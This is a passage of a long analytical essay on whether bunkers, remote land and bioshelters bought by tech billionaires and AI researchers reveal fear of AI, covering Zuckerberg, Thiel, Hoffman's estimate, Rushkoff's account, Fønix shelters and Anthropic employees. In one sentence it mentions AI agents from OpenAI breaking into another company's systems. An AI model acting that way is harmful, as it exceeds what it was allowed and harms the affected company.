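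Planning documents are good evidence of what an owner intends to build, and better than anything available on Altman's basements. They don't usually record why, and TIME found the shelter's purpose unclear from the reporting on them. Descriptions of some of the features that sound most like doomsday preparation are partly interpretation. *Mark Zuckerberg insists the 5,000-square-foot underground structure…* (Smith, 2024) quotes Wired's description of "what appears to be a blast-resistant door". By 2025, Scrimgeour was telling Hawaiʻi Public Radio without qualification that the door was blast-resistant.

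The reports also differ on whether the shelter or the whole property will have its own food and energy supplies. It is the shelter according to TIME and Smith, and the property according to Morris and Fox Business' *Mark Zuckerberg’s Hawaii property to feature giant underground bunker, treehouses*. The difference matters because a sealed shelter stocked with food suggests that its owner expects to stay inside it, whereas a cattle ranch produces food whether or not its owner fears a catastrophe. The second version seems more likely, since Wired also described farming and a large water tank that serve the whole estate.

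Painters, electricians, carpenters and security guards all signed confidentiality agreements, and Smith reports that the project's managers forbade different crews to speak to one another. Anonymous workers told Wired they suspected "some sort of postapocalyptic bunker" or even "a vast underground city", but each crew saw only its own part of the site, so these guesses add little to what the plans show. The secrecy is also weak evidence about the shelter in particular, because it covered the treehouses too. Zuckerberg has other reasons to want privacy on Kauai. In 2017 he dropped lawsuits over small family-held plots inside the estate after local protests, and his more recent purchases have caused further resentment.

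### How much of the money is for the shelter

Wired put the whole project at about $270 million, which Fox Business breaks down into roughly $170 million for land and $100 million for building. The building figure must cover two mansions, a gym, pools, a tennis court and the guest houses as well as the shelter, and nobody has published a separate price for the shelter. Headlines that give the full sum as the cost of a bunker therefore greatly overstate it. Even the full sum was about 0.2 per cent of the fortune that Forbes then credited to Zuckerberg.

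In 2025 Zuckerberg paid $65 million for another 962 acres, bringing the estate to about 2,300 acres, according to The Inertia's *Mark Zuckerberg's Growing Kauai Estate Is Built on a Burial Ground*. In July of that year, Scrimgeour estimated that spending on the estate had passed $300 million, close to the county's annual operating budget. The New Daily (2025) reports plans for three more large buildings, which Zuckerberg's spokesperson described as guest housing.

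Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg is joining Jeff Bezos in Miami’s billionaire bunker*, reports that Zuckerberg also owns eleven houses in one neighbourhood of Palo Alto, California, which he bought over more than a decade for $110 million, along with a $59 million retreat on Lake Tahoe and a $23 million mansion in Washington. In February 2026 he was reportedly buying a house on Indian Creek, a man-made island near Miami. A local agent estimated that a property like his would sell for $150 million to $200 million. Together these homes probably cost more than the Hawaiian estate.

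Indian Creek's nickname, the "billionaire bunker", refers to its gated bridge and a private police force that patrols by land, air and water. These would keep out burglars and photographers, but the island would be a strange choice for someone planning to outlast a collapse of society, because it lies on a hurricane coast beside a large city and most of its interior is a golf course. The purchase also came as California considered a one-off 5% tax on billionaires, which may explain it better than fear does.

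Zuckerberg has also added about 7,000 square feet of underground space in Palo Alto, more than on Kauai, according to the New York Times. The spaces are basements on the permits, but some neighbours call them bunkers. In a suburb like this, where land is expensive and building upwards is strictly limited, rich owners often dig to get more room. Without details of what is in the spaces, their size is very weak evidence that he expects a catastrophe.

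### "It's like a basement"

Zuckerberg at first treated the story as a joke. Fox Business reports that in January 2024 he posted a clip of himself playing video games in a room with rows of seats, captioned "When your wife catches you in the 'bunker'". In December 2024, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether the underground space was a doomsday bunker. He answered, "No, I think that's just like a little shelter," and added, "It's like a basement."

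The plans partly support Zuckerberg's description of the space as a little shelter and a basement. He did call it a shelter, and "little" is defensible next to 57,000 square feet of mansion, though Smith points out that the space is more than twice the size of an average American family home. "Basement" is an understatement, because ordinary basements don't have concrete-filled doors or a ladder to an escape hatch. Whoever designed those features was planning for people who might have to shut themselves in and might not be able to leave the way they came.

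Whether the shelter is a doomsday bunker depends mainly on how long people could live in it. A storm shelter has to protect its occupants for about a day. A fallout shelter needs thick cover overhead, filtered air and perhaps two weeks of supplies, and a shelter for a long pandemic or a societal collapse would need far more. The published descriptions mention a living space and a mechanical room, which would suit any of these uses, but not the details that would settle the question, such as air filters, sleeping quarters and the thickness of the roof. The shelter could be anything from an extravagant storm cellar to a serious refuge from war, and Zuckerberg's denial is consistent with most of that range.

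### Hurricanes, a missile alert and supplies by sea

When TIME asked what the shelter was for, Zuckerberg's spokesperson, Brandi Hoffine Barr, said that Kauai County encourages homeowners to build shelters, but did not directly say what this one was for. The county does encourage them. According to The Garden Island, Kauai was the first municipality in the United States to give a property-tax break for hurricane-resistant rooms, and the County of Kauaʻi's *Claim for Safe Room Exemption* (2025) is a current form for claiming it.

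The county had a strong reason. On 11 September 1992, Hurricane Iniki hit Kauai with sustained winds of 140 miles an hour and gusts of 175, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. It damaged more than 14,000 homes and left some residents without electricity for up to three months. In September 2026 a much weaker storm, Hurricane Lowell, passed west of the island. AP's *Hawaii's western islands hit by fierce winds from Hurricane Lowell* (2026) reports that nearly all of the electricity cooperative's roughly 35,000 members lost power and that the island's only commercial airport closed. *Kauaʻi Vacation Rental Owners Urged To Take In Displaced Families* (Fujii-Oride, 2026) adds that the storm destroyed at least ten homes and badly damaged 67. A week later, part of the north shore still had no power.

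The County of Kauaʻi warns that most of its public refuge areas were not designed to hurricane-shelter standards and are a last resort. According to News From The States, when reporters asked how strong the buildings were, the county was among those that said the information was not tracked or not readily available. The Hawaii Department of Health's *CASPER 2024 Infographic* (2024) reports that 74% of Kauai households planned to stay home in the weakest category of hurricane, and 33% in the strongest.

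Hurricanes give anyone building a large house on Kauai good reason to include a strong room, whatever they think about technology. The concrete-filled door would stop flying timber, and a second exit is sensible in any underground room whose door might be blocked by debris. But a hurricane shelter can be much smaller than Zuckerberg's. The Garden Island describes a steel safe room that costs from about $4,000, goes up in an afternoon and doubles as a garden shed. Hurricanes don't explain why he would want 5,000 square feet at the end of a tunnel, unless he means to protect guests and staff as well as his family, or builds everything on that scale, as the rest of the estate suggests.

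Hawaii also had a nuclear scare on the morning of 13 January 2018, when a state emergency worker sent an alert to phones across the islands warning of an incoming ballistic missile and saying it was not a drill. Officials took 38 minutes to send a correction. North Korea had tested missiles capable of reaching Hawaii the year before, and residents learned during those 38 minutes that the state had no designated public fallout shelters. The navy also runs a large missile range on Kauai's west coast, which could be a target. A shelter that people can reach from either mansion without going outdoors suits a warning of about fifteen minutes, and a blast-resistant door makes more sense against a missile than against a storm. Nobody has reported that the alert influenced the design, but it would have been natural for a client to mention it to an architect.

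The independent food and energy have an even more ordinary explanation. By common estimates, Hawaii brings in 85 to 90% of its food, and Kauai gets most of its supplies through a port that a bad storm can close. A household there that wants to be comfortable for a month after a hurricane needs its own water, power and food. (The same dependence makes Kauai a mixed choice for anyone who expects a long collapse. Few strangers could reach it, but its 73,000 residents would soon be hungry.)

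### The land came first

Rogelberg (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg feeds his cows macadamia nuts and beer*, dates the first purchases on Kauai to 2014. Zuckerberg's company, then called Facebook, had opened an AI research laboratory only a few months earlier, and he was not talking about building anything like AGI. He announced that aim in January 2024. By then the compound was partly complete and Wired had published the shelter's plans. Meta set up its superintelligence laboratory in June 2025.

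Zuckerberg's 2024 decision to pursue AGI cannot have prompted the shelter, which was already planned in 2023. He may have become alarmed about AI earlier, for instance when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and added the shelter to an existing project. The designers would have had to work quickly, since the plans included a tunnel joining two mansions, but the public reporting doesn't rule this out.

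The 962 acres Zuckerberg bought in 2025 are ranchland, and no report places a shelter on them, although the purchase roughly coincided with the turn to superintelligence. Rogelberg reports that on a podcast in the summer of 2026, Zuckerberg still described the ranch as a place for hobbies, mainly breeding cattle for "the highest-quality beef in the world", which he does not sell. He called the project "very low stakes".

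### What he has said about AI

Zuckerberg has dismissed warnings of AI catastrophe for about as long as he has owned the land. In 2016 he wrote on Facebook that a huge danger from AI seemed far-fetched and "much less likely than disasters due to widespread disease, violence, etc." In July 2017, when asked about Elon Musk's warnings during a live video, he said he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called doing so "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited".

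Zuckerberg did not sign the May 2023 statement on AI extinction risk that Altman and Sutskever signed. In spring 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it made sense to worry about AI helping people make biological weapons, and that Meta would stop publishing its models if their abilities changed in a way that made publishing them irresponsible. He was more concerned that an untrustworthy government or company might have much stronger AI than everyone else. In an open letter in July 2024, he wrote of "truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios" and argued that openly published models would be safer than closed ones.

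Zuckerberg's tone had shifted a little by July 2025, when he conceded in a letter on "personal superintelligence" that the technology would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. This is a much milder warning than Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe, and Zuckerberg wrote it well after the shelter was planned.

Zuckerberg's decisions at Meta are consistent with what he has said. For several years the company gave away the weights of its most capable models, the numbers needed to run or alter them. Meta cannot take the weights back once people have copies, so someone who secretly expected AI to cause a catastrophe would be unlikely to release them. These releases are better evidence of his beliefs than the shelter's concrete door, which could be there to protect against bad weather.

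### A shelter without the fear

Among AI leaders, the most elaborate shelter on public record belongs to Zuckerberg, one of those least worried about AI. If fear of AI led these people to build, the best shelters should tend to belong to the leaders who rate the danger highest, but Amodei has no widely reported bunker. A handful of cases can't establish a pattern, but they show that a person can build on this scale without any visible fear of AI. The more often that happens, the closer the likelihood ratio comes to 1.

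The shelter alone can't show that Zuckerberg is hiding a fear of catastrophe, because that fear is supposed to explain the shelter. He does have commercial reasons to sound calm, and his denial about the bunker was not wholly frank. But if a shelter counts as evidence of fear even when its owner sounds calm, nothing an owner says could count against the theory. Independent testimony would help, such as colleagues describing private alarm at Meta as Coxon described it at Anthropic, but none is publicly known.

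Zuckerberg's 2016 post is more informative than the denial. He wrote it when few people cared what he was building on Kauai, and in it he said disease and violence were more likely to cause disaster than AI. Someone who believed that might well want a remote ranch with a strong room and its own food supply, but he could also have been preparing only for another hurricane like Iniki.

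## Peter Thiel, New Zealand and Reid Hoffman's estimate

Articles about billionaire preppers regularly name Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, although no plans for a shelter like Zuckerberg's are publicly known. They do so mainly because of New Zealand, where Thiel is a citizen and owns land, and where Altman planned to fly with him in a pandemic.

### A passport after twelve days

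Thiel applied for New Zealand citizenship in January 2011. According to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *New Zealand Citizenship of Mr Peter Thiel* (2017), the responsible minister approved the application that June under a clause for exceptional cases, and Thiel attended a private ceremony at the consulate in Santa Monica, California, in August. Applicants normally had to spend more than 1,300 days in the country over five years, but Thiel had spent 12, RNZ (2017) reported after the department stopped trying to keep the number private.

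In his citizenship application, Thiel wrote that he had found "no other country that aligns more with my view of the future". He also praised New Zealand's people, environmental ethic and attitude to business, according to The Advocate. KSL's *Peter Thiel became New Zealand citizen in California in 2011* reports that he already owned a home there but told officials he would keep living in the United States to run his companies. According to NBR's *Philanthropy, entrepreneurial skills were reasons for Thiel citizenship* (2017), the government accepted his entrepreneurial skills and philanthropy as the exceptional circumstances for granting him citizenship.

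None of these reasons concerns a disaster. But officials blacked out parts of the file, and an applicant who wanted a place to hide would have been unwise to say so. The passport would have suited that purpose. When New Zealand closed its border in 2020, citizens could still return, but a foreigner with a bunker there might not have been able to reach it.

The suspicion that Thiel wanted a refuge owes much to timing. His New Zealand citizenship became public in January 2017, days after the New Yorker had named the country as a favoured refuge for the rich, as Fortune (2017) pointed out. A week later The Intercept (2017) speculated that his "view of the future" involved him and other billionaires sitting out an apocalypse in "armored bunkers". In 2025 Harrison Dupré stated as fact that Thiel "intends to flee" to his New Zealand property if society collapses.

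### A lodge that walkers could see

The property is 193 hectares of lakefront near the South Island town of Wānaka. Thiel bought it in 2015, according to The Wānaka App's *How Peter Thiel got citizenship* (2021), and as a citizen he did not need the consent that foreigners generally need to buy such land. His company later applied to build a lodge there. The Otago Daily Times' *Lodge’s fate sealed as Thiel appeal fails* describes four grass-roofed buildings for up to 30 guests, about seven kilometres from the town centre. Harker, who covered the application for a local news site, wrote that the plans included several pools, libraries and a spa, and at first a meditation building.

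The council's commissioners refused permission in 2022. The NZ Herald reports that they thought a 330-metre-long building would be too visible from a public walking track and would dominate a protected landscape. The Environment Court rejected an appeal, and Thiel then appeared to drop the project, according to the Otago Daily Times article *US billionaire appears to give up on lodge build*.

RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, inferred in 2025 that Thiel had meant to retreat to this "massive, bunker-like complex". It also said Thiel told Altman that he would escape there after a natural disaster or political breakdown. The New Yorker's profile of Altman instead described the plan as Altman's, for use in a pandemic.

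RTÉ's description seems to rest on the plan to set the buildings into a hillside. In a protected landscape, that is an obvious way to make a large building less conspicuous, and the case depended on how conspicuous it was. A 30-guest lodge could shelter people in a crisis, particularly one this remote. But someone who wanted a secret refuge would be very unlikely to have published the floor plans and argued about them in court, and someone who thought his life might depend on it would probably have proposed a smaller design afterwards.

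### A mansion in Buenos Aires

In 2026 the speculation moved to Argentina, where Thiel bought a mansion in Barrio Parque, one of the most expensive parts of Buenos Aires. Perfil's *Los abogados argentinos detrás de la llegada de Peter Thiel* (2026) traces the purchase through official documents and puts the price at $13.5 million, while La Nación's *La mansión de US$12 millones de Peter Thiel en Buenos Aires* (2026) gives $12 million. Whether he has moved there is less clear. In June, González's *A Peter Thiel no le anda el timbre* (2026) reported rumours that he was leaving the country. In August, La Nación described him as a visitor who was staying two months and had met President Javier Milei.

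Other people have supplied the motives for Thiel's move to Argentina. Perfil's *El experimento temerario de Thiel en Argentina* (2026) lists the libertarian ideas he shares with Milei, energy investments, plans for private cities and, last, refuge from a nuclear war. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel Flees to Argentina*, by a critic of Silicon Valley's right wing, interprets the move as a sign that Thiel lacks confidence in the Trump administration. New Lines Magazine finds it more plausible that he is extending a political project than running away.

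Fear of nuclear war could explain Argentina and New Zealand equally well, since a war between the great powers would mostly hit the northern hemisphere. But a mansion in the middle of a huge city, with journalists outside the door, is a bad place to sit out hunger or riots. Its location is convenient for an investor who admires the president.

### What wealthy preppers told Evan Osnos

"Survival of the Richest", by Evan Osnos, made New Zealand famous as a refuge when it appeared in the New Yorker in January 2017. It is also the best source on what rich preppers feared before the current AI boom, because several of them told him. Osnos discussed his findings at length that month in a radio interview, Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*. He had come across the subject by accident, when the head of a technology company sat next to him on a plane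 and suggested it.

Steve Huffman, the chief executive of Reddit, had laser eye surgery so that he would not depend on glasses or contact lenses if shops stopped getting deliveries. He also kept food, guns, ammunition and a couple of motorcycles for getting out of town. He worried about a temporary collapse of government. Antonio García Martínez, who had worked at Facebook, bought five acres on an island in the Pacific Northwest during the 2016 election campaign and took generators, solar panels and thousands of rounds of ammunition there. He thought that Americans were losing the shared beliefs that held the country together. Marvin Liao, a venture capitalist, bought weapons and took archery lessons, Quartz reports.

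Justin Kan, who co-founded the video site Twitch, got a call from a friend at a hedge fund after Donald Trump's election. The friend saw a home abroad as a kind of insurance, saying its expected value would be very high if Trump turned out to be a dictator. Robert Johnson, who ran an economics institute and had once worked for the investor George Soros, told Osnos that wealthy acquaintances were discussing private planes and how to fit the pilot's family on board. Naked Capitalism (2017) reprints his institute's account, in which the underlying fear is of unrest caused by inequality.

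Osnos also visited the Survival Condo Project, which a developer had built for about $20 million in a decommissioned missile silo in Kansas. A whole underground apartment cost around $3 million, and the silo had food and fuel for 75 people. The developer said he had sold every unit but his own.

When the interviewer, Terry Gross, asked which scenarios these people had in mind, Osnos mentioned a pandemic, an earthquake on the San Andreas fault and civil unrest, and later the hacking of the power grid and the internet. He added that they thought more about the aftermath than about the initial event. People need much the same supplies when shops are empty and police are absent, whatever the cause, so readers can infer almost nothing from the purchases about which disaster the buyer expects.

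### AI and the pitchforks

Osnos mentions artificial intelligence twice in the interview, both times in relation to jobs. He describes a "fairly prevalent fear" that driverless cars and lorries would put many Americans out of work, and that those Americans would turn on the people responsible for the technology. Max Levchin, another PayPal co-founder, called this worry "the pitchforks". Levchin disapproved of prepping, and would ask friends who talked about the apocalypse how much they had given to their local homeless shelter.

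This is a pessimistic belief about AI, so AI did play some part in the preparations of 2017. But it is very different from the fear that AI will escape human control. In this scenario, people turn on the owners of the machines because the machines do what their owners want and make them rich. An engineer could expect that outcome while thinking that AI would never harm anyone except through the labour market. A guarded house far from a city would be a sensible purchase for that engineer, but not for someone who expected a hostile superintelligence.

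Reports that describe these people only as "worried about AI" combine the two fears. The distinction also matters when judging an owner's honesty by their shelter. Technology leaders have been fairly open about automation eliminating jobs, so an owner hiding from angry drivers is not necessarily concealing anything about extinction.

### Fifty per cent of whom, and of what?

The most widely repeated number on this subject also comes from Osnos's article. Reid Hoffman told Osnos that "fifty-plus percent" of Silicon Valley billionaires had some apocalypse insurance, meaning a hideaway bought in case society breaks down. Hoffman had not surveyed anyone and was guessing, presumably based on people he knew.

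Hoffman's acquaintances may not be typical. *THE BUNKER CLASS* (Stacy, 2026) quotes him comparing the subject to a secret society. Saying that you are buying a house in New Zealand works as a "wink, wink", after which the other person may mention a broker who sells old missile silos. People presumably talk like this to listeners who seem sympathetic, and such a listener would hear about more hideaways than a random billionaire would. But some owners tell nobody. The true share in 2017 could have been well below or well above half.

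Hoffman's idea of insurance was also broad. He likened the choice to buying a vacation home that is also a "safety blanket for this thing that scares me", so a holiday house with a good well might count. The vacation-home comparison disappeared almost at once. By 24 January 2017, domain-b's *Silicon Valley elite preparing for apocalypse* (2017) gave "an underground bunker" as its example of what more than half of them had bought. Very rich people commonly own remote holiday houses, and they may decide only afterwards that one would be useful in a collapse.

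Writers usually cite the estimate to suggest that fear is widespread among the very rich. It may be, but a share that high limits what one person's property can reveal about their beliefs. Suppose that half of all billionaires own a hideaway and, as in the earlier invented example, that 30 in every 100 fear AI. Even if all 30 owned one, they would be 30 of the 50 owners, so a given owner would have a 60% chance of fearing AI. When half of a group owns something, ownership can at most double the chance that a member holds a particular belief, and it comes close to doubling it only if nearly everyone with the belief buys one. Nobody has shown that this is true of hideaways.

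### A 2017 guess in the news of 2026

Hoffman's estimate circulated again in late 2026. Stacy's newsletter quoted it in September to support the claim that bunker-building is an "accelerating industry", without saying how old the estimate was. Russian media then summarised a December article on Silicon Valley's bunkers in the German tabloid Bild. The Moscow radio station Говорит Москва attributes to Hoffman the estimate that more than half of the valley's billionaires "already" have such insurance. Петров (2026), in *Миллиардеры из Кремниевой долины строят бункеры на случай апокалипсиса* ("Silicon Valley billionaires are building bunkers in case of an apocalypse"), does not name Hoffman and attributes to "some estimates" the claim that every second billionaire has bought it. Neither summary gives the year of the estimate. Bild may have included it, but readers of either summary are likely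 to mistake a guess from January 2017 for a current finding.

According to Говорит Москва, Bild reports that demand for shelters has grown in recent years, amid warnings about AI and international tension. Next to that report, Hoffman's estimate looks like a response to the warnings, but he made it almost six years before ChatGPT appeared. The growth in demand would be more relevant if it were well documented, but the firms reporting it sell shelters, and wars in Europe and the Middle East could explain it without AI.

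Der Spiegel's November 2026 article on the "princes of AI" raises a similar difficulty. A headline on RBC's summary says technology billionaires are preparing for the possible end of civilisation "because of AI". Another Russian outlet, Life.ru, summarises the article more carefully. It dates Altman's list of supplies to 2016 and says the catastrophes include some connected with the billionaires' own technology, which leaves room for others. It mentions Thiel's foreign property, most of which he acquired long before anyone described him as an AI leader. It also reports that AI developers are modelling a cyberattack that would knock out banks, the internet, power stations and water supplies at once. This modelling is recent and concerns AI companies, but planning for a cyberattack is ordinary risk management and is little evidence of what a company's founder privately expects.

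### Rushkoff and "the Event"

*How tech's richest plan to save themselves after the apocalypse* (Rushkoff, 2018) is the most damning portrait of wealthy preppers. In the essay, written for Medium and republished by the Guardian, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff recalls being invited to a luxury resort to speak about the future of technology, for the largest fee anyone had ever offered him. He expected an audience of a hundred or so bankers but found himself at a table with five very rich men, mostly from hedge funds, who had their own questions.

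The men wanted to know whether New Zealand or Alaska would be the better place to go. One, the head of a brokerage, had almost finished an underground bunker and asked how he could keep control of his guards after "the Event", their name for any collapse of society, whether from environmental collapse, unrest, a nuclear explosion, an unstoppable virus or a hack that disabled everything. He would need armed guards to keep out the crowds, but they might not obey once money was worthless. The men considered locks on the food supply that only they could open, collars to discipline the guards, and robot guards, if somebody could build them in time. They discussed advanced technology as a form of protection and did not list AI among the dangers.

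Rushkoff advised them to treat their guards well now. In *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, he concludes that all such people now want from technology is "escape from the rest of us". He thinks they see wealth as protection from damage that they help cause by the way they get rich. If he is right, they build bunkers more out of something like guilt than because they predict a catastrophe.

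The argument is strongest for unrest. Men who made fortunes from an economy that leaves many people behind would have reason to fear those people, and Levchin's friends said much the same. It is weaker for a virus or an earthquake, which would threaten a billionaire however he had earned his money. It is also hard to test, because Rushkoff names none of the five men, so the scene depends on his memory and his account of their tone. Small details have changed between tellings. The 2018 version put the fee at about half his annual salary, while Blätter's *Prepper mit Milliarden* (2025), a German version, put it at about a third. This is little reason to doubt that the meeting took place, but there is more reason to doubt that five unidentified financiers can represent the people who build AI. In a passage Blätter prints, Rushkoff mentions Altman, Thiel and Musk only as men whose ideas had inspired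 the group.

### Preparations older than the boom

A purchase made in 2011 or 2015 came too early to be a reaction to ChatGPT or the race for AGI that followed, but it could still have been a reaction to AI, because a small number of people were already worried. Thiel knew them better than almost any other investor did. In the 2000s he gave money to the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence, and in 2015 OpenAI named him among its backers. The early date of his New Zealand passport therefore doesn't rule out fear of AI as a motive the way it might for a property magnate, but there is no evidence that such a fear had anything to do with the passport. By 2025 he was lecturing on a different danger, that alarm about AI and other threats would lead people to accept a world government.

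The older cases are mainly useful as a comparison. They show that rich people in technology and finance were buying remote land, weapons and silo apartments when hardly any of them spoke of losing control of AI. Anyone who argues that fear of AI now drives such purchases therefore needs to show a change, such as more hideaways than before or a faster rise among people who run AI laboratories than among people who run hedge funds. Hoffman's guess could have served as a rough starting point for 2017, but nobody has published a second estimate, and repeating the first one in 2026 does not show whether anything has changed.

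The alternative is to look for people who named AI as the danger when they prepared, and who chose their preparations with AI in mind.

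## Preparations made explicitly for AI: bioshelters, remote land and the Nauru proposal

An AI researcher whom Rob Price of Business Insider gives the pseudonym "Henry" says he is preparing because of AI. Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?*, a summary of Price's article, reports that Henry sees a roughly 50% chance that within a few years AI will be advanced enough to threaten humanity. He wants a bioshelter, a sealed space with filtered air, to keep out airborne germs, particularly one that an AI creates or helps someone create. He plans to get a filtered tent and three years of food for under $10,000, then some land in California.

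The tent is much more informative about its builder's fears than Altman's guns or Zuckerberg's concrete door. It would be nearly useless in a riot, an earthquake or an air raid, so anyone who builds one is almost certainly worried about germs. But a natural pandemic or a laboratory accident would justify the same tent, and only Henry's own explanation connects his to AI. He has little reason to make that up, since he uses a pseudonym and gains no publicity. The pseudonym also means that outsiders cannot check whether he has built anything, and Holistic News describes only what he wants to build.

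### How filtered air keeps germs out

A fan blows filtered outside air into the tent faster than it can leak away, which keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than the pressure outside. Air flows out through any small gap, so a germ would have to travel against the flow to get in. Engineers at the University of Minnesota used the same principle during the COVID-19 pandemic in a booth for health workers taking samples from patients. Their paper *A positive pressure testing booth for sample collection* describes how the worker stays inside in filtered air and reaches the patient through glove ports.

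The filter is usually a HEPA filter, a dense mat of fine fibres. One common grade stops 99.95% of particles, which is a great help against an ordinary virus. In a December 2024 post, Ulrik Horn, an entrepreneur who designs bioshelters, plans for the greater threat of mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise them.

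Horn assumes that one inhaled bacterium could kill everyone in the shelter, and he wants at most a 1% chance of that in a year. Four people breathing 40 cubic metres a day each need nearly 60,000 cubic metres of air a year, which he rounds up to 100,000. The dirtiest outdoor air he found on record, from dust storms, holds about 10 million live microbes per cubic metre. If all of them were mirror bacteria, about 10¹² would reach the filters in a year. To keep the chance that any get through to 1%, the filters can let through no more than one in 10¹⁴.

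One HEPA filter falls far short of this, but several in a row multiply their effect. Five would pass one particle in 2,000⁵, or about one in 3 × 10¹⁶, if each worked as well as the first. Real filters do somewhat worse, partly because the particles that slip through the first tend to be of a size that the others also catch badly. Horn cites tests at the Los Alamos laboratory of filters for plutonium dust, in which a series passed one particle in 10¹² on average and one in 10¹⁰ at worst. He is fairly certain that the design can reach 10¹⁴. If it only matched the average test result, about one bacterium would get in over the year, and at the worst result about a hundred would. On his own assumption, either would probably be fatal. (The air in his example is as dirty as a dust storm all year round, however, and a germ that spreads mainly between people would be far rarer outdoors.)

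The filters may be the easiest part. Strong gusts can overcome the pressure inside, so Horn would put the tent in a garage or a barn. A large tear or a stopped fan would end the protection. The people inside have to get rid of up to 50 litres of waste a day without letting anything back in. The best protective suit Horn found lets through about one particle in 50,000 or 100,000, but an hour outside would require one that lets through only about one in 10 million. Henry is planning for three years, though Horn says nobody knows what it is like to live in such a tent with other people for a long time.

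### What Fønix sells for $39,000

Horn has founded a company, Fønix, to sell a shelter of this kind for up to four people for $39,000, with first deliveries planned for 2026. According to Horn's post, $10,300 of that is for an inflatable bubble of the type some desert hotels use, $3,900 for filters and ducts, about $4,000 for sterile water and about $2,000 for waste. The rest covers design, assembly, overheads and a return for investors. Buyers need to add food, at about $1,200 per person per year, and perhaps $12,000 of solar panels and batteries in case the grid fails.

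At these prices, Henry's budget looks tight but possible. Food for one person for three years would cost $3,600 and good filters $3,900, which leaves less than $2,500 for the tent, the fan and the water. For electricity, he would have to rely on the grid continuing to work for all three years.

The threats Horn described in 2024 did not include AI. He was most concerned about terrorists, and also about researchers who might let mirror bacteria escape by accident. By the time he spoke to Price, he thought AI would be able to create mirror life within five to ten years, and Fønix was warning on its website of "Pandemics engineered by AI". The site also describes civilisation's new tools as "more powerful than nuclear weapons" and ends with "Fønix is the answer", although Horn had said in 2024 that he wanted to steer clear of "prepper marketing".

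Horn may simply have changed his mind as AI improved. He had worked on shelters for two years before he wrote the post, and he said in it that most effort should go into preventing a mirror-life disaster rather than surviving one, which a salesman would have little reason to say. Still, he now earns money from the fear he describes, so his statements about AI deserve less weight than Henry's. His customers' beliefs would be more interesting, but Holistic News mentions no buyers. A customer might also never think about AI, since the shelter would work equally well against a germ from any source, and Horn suggests putting it on the lawn in ordinary times for guests or teenagers.

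### Anthropic employees and remote land

According to Huxiu, the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that some early employees of Anthropic, a leading AI company, were considering buying land in remote parts of the United States so that they could leave quickly if AI went wrong. Of the reports covered here, this one comes closest to the popular image of AI insiders with an escape plan.

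Other outlets that relayed the story disagree about what happened and when. The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) says in its headline that tech workers "buy bunkers", but its text says only that some Anthropic employees are scouting remote properties for private refuges. Vesti.az's *В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* (2026) ("Anthropic discussed a refuge in case of an AI catastrophe") states that people discussed buying land but did not buy it. It also places the discussion in the company's early days, whereas Huxiu and The Korea Daily describe the activity as ongoing. The phrase "early employees" could easily have caused the confusion.

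None of these three outlets gives the number of people involved. DoNews' *Anthropic员工秘密筹划AI失控避难预案* (2026) ("Anthropic employees secretly plan a refuge for when AI gets out of control") refers to "several" early employees and says they played out doomsday scenarios in a private Slack channel. It also quotes Anthropic's answer that its more than 3,500 employees hold a variety of views. If "several" meant ten, that would be less than 0.3% of the staff. According to a notice at the bottom, a language model wrote the DoNews item, so its details are only leads that need confirmation.

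The date matters because readers are likely to take the story as a sign that insiders have recently seen something alarming in their own models. That inference would be reasonable if employees began looking for land in the summer of 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI had broken into another company's systems. But if they talked about it in 2021 or 2022, when Anthropic was a small start-up, they had seen nothing of the sort, and would have brought the worry with them to a company whose founders were already known for it.

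Either way, these employees had a survivable disaster in mind. Vesti.az describes the feared event as a collapse of civilisation, and a person who plans to drive to a cabin "if AI goes wrong" expects the roads, the cabin and its food to still be there. The story is similar to Sutskever's bunker as evidence. Both connect a refuge directly to AI, but nobody is known to have spent any money on either.

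### Guns and land "at an exponential rate"

In October 2026, Philip Johnston, the founder of Starcloud, which wants to put data centres in orbit, claimed that researchers at AI laboratories are hoarding guns and buying rural land at an exponential rate, according to the Chinese financial-news site Wallstreetcn. Johnston thinks this instinctive fear is itself a sign that superintelligence tends to destroy its makers. He considers this the most likely answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why such a vast universe shows no trace of other civilisations.

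Wallstreetcn gives no figures with the claim, and nobody else appears to have published any. To show exponential growth, Johnston would need counts from at least three dates, because growth is exponential only if a number multiplies by the same factor in each period. These counts would be hard to collect. Federal law bars the government from keeping a national register of gun owners. Land records are public in most counties, but they name the owner, not the employer, and wealthy buyers often buy through a company to conceal their names. The obvious method would be an anonymous survey of laboratory staff.

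Even a correct count could mislead, because the laboratories have hired so quickly. If a laboratory grew from 200 employees to 3,200 in four years, and one employee in 50 owned rural land throughout, the number of landowners would rise from 4 to 64, doubling every year, even if nobody had become more afraid. To establish that fear is growing, Johnston would at least have to show that the share of employees who own land has risen.

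He may be generalising from people he has met, or from the Wall Street Journal's story, which had come out shortly before. His argument is also circular if nobody knows why the researchers are buying guns and land. He treats the purchases as evidence of fear, and the fear as evidence of danger, but someone who already doubts that AI is dangerous can explain the purchases in many other ways.

### The Nauru memo

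Articles about fear of AI often mention a plan to buy Nauru, a Pacific island state of 21 square kilometres and about 12,000 people, though it is doubtful whether the plan had anything to do with AI. It came to light in July 2023, when the new managers of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, sued its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and other former executives. The complaint quotes a memo that proposed buying Nauru and building a bunker or shelter there for an event in which 50% to 99.99% of people die. The aim was to make sure that most "EAs" survived, meaning effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. The memo also proposed a laboratory and rules for human genetic enhancement.

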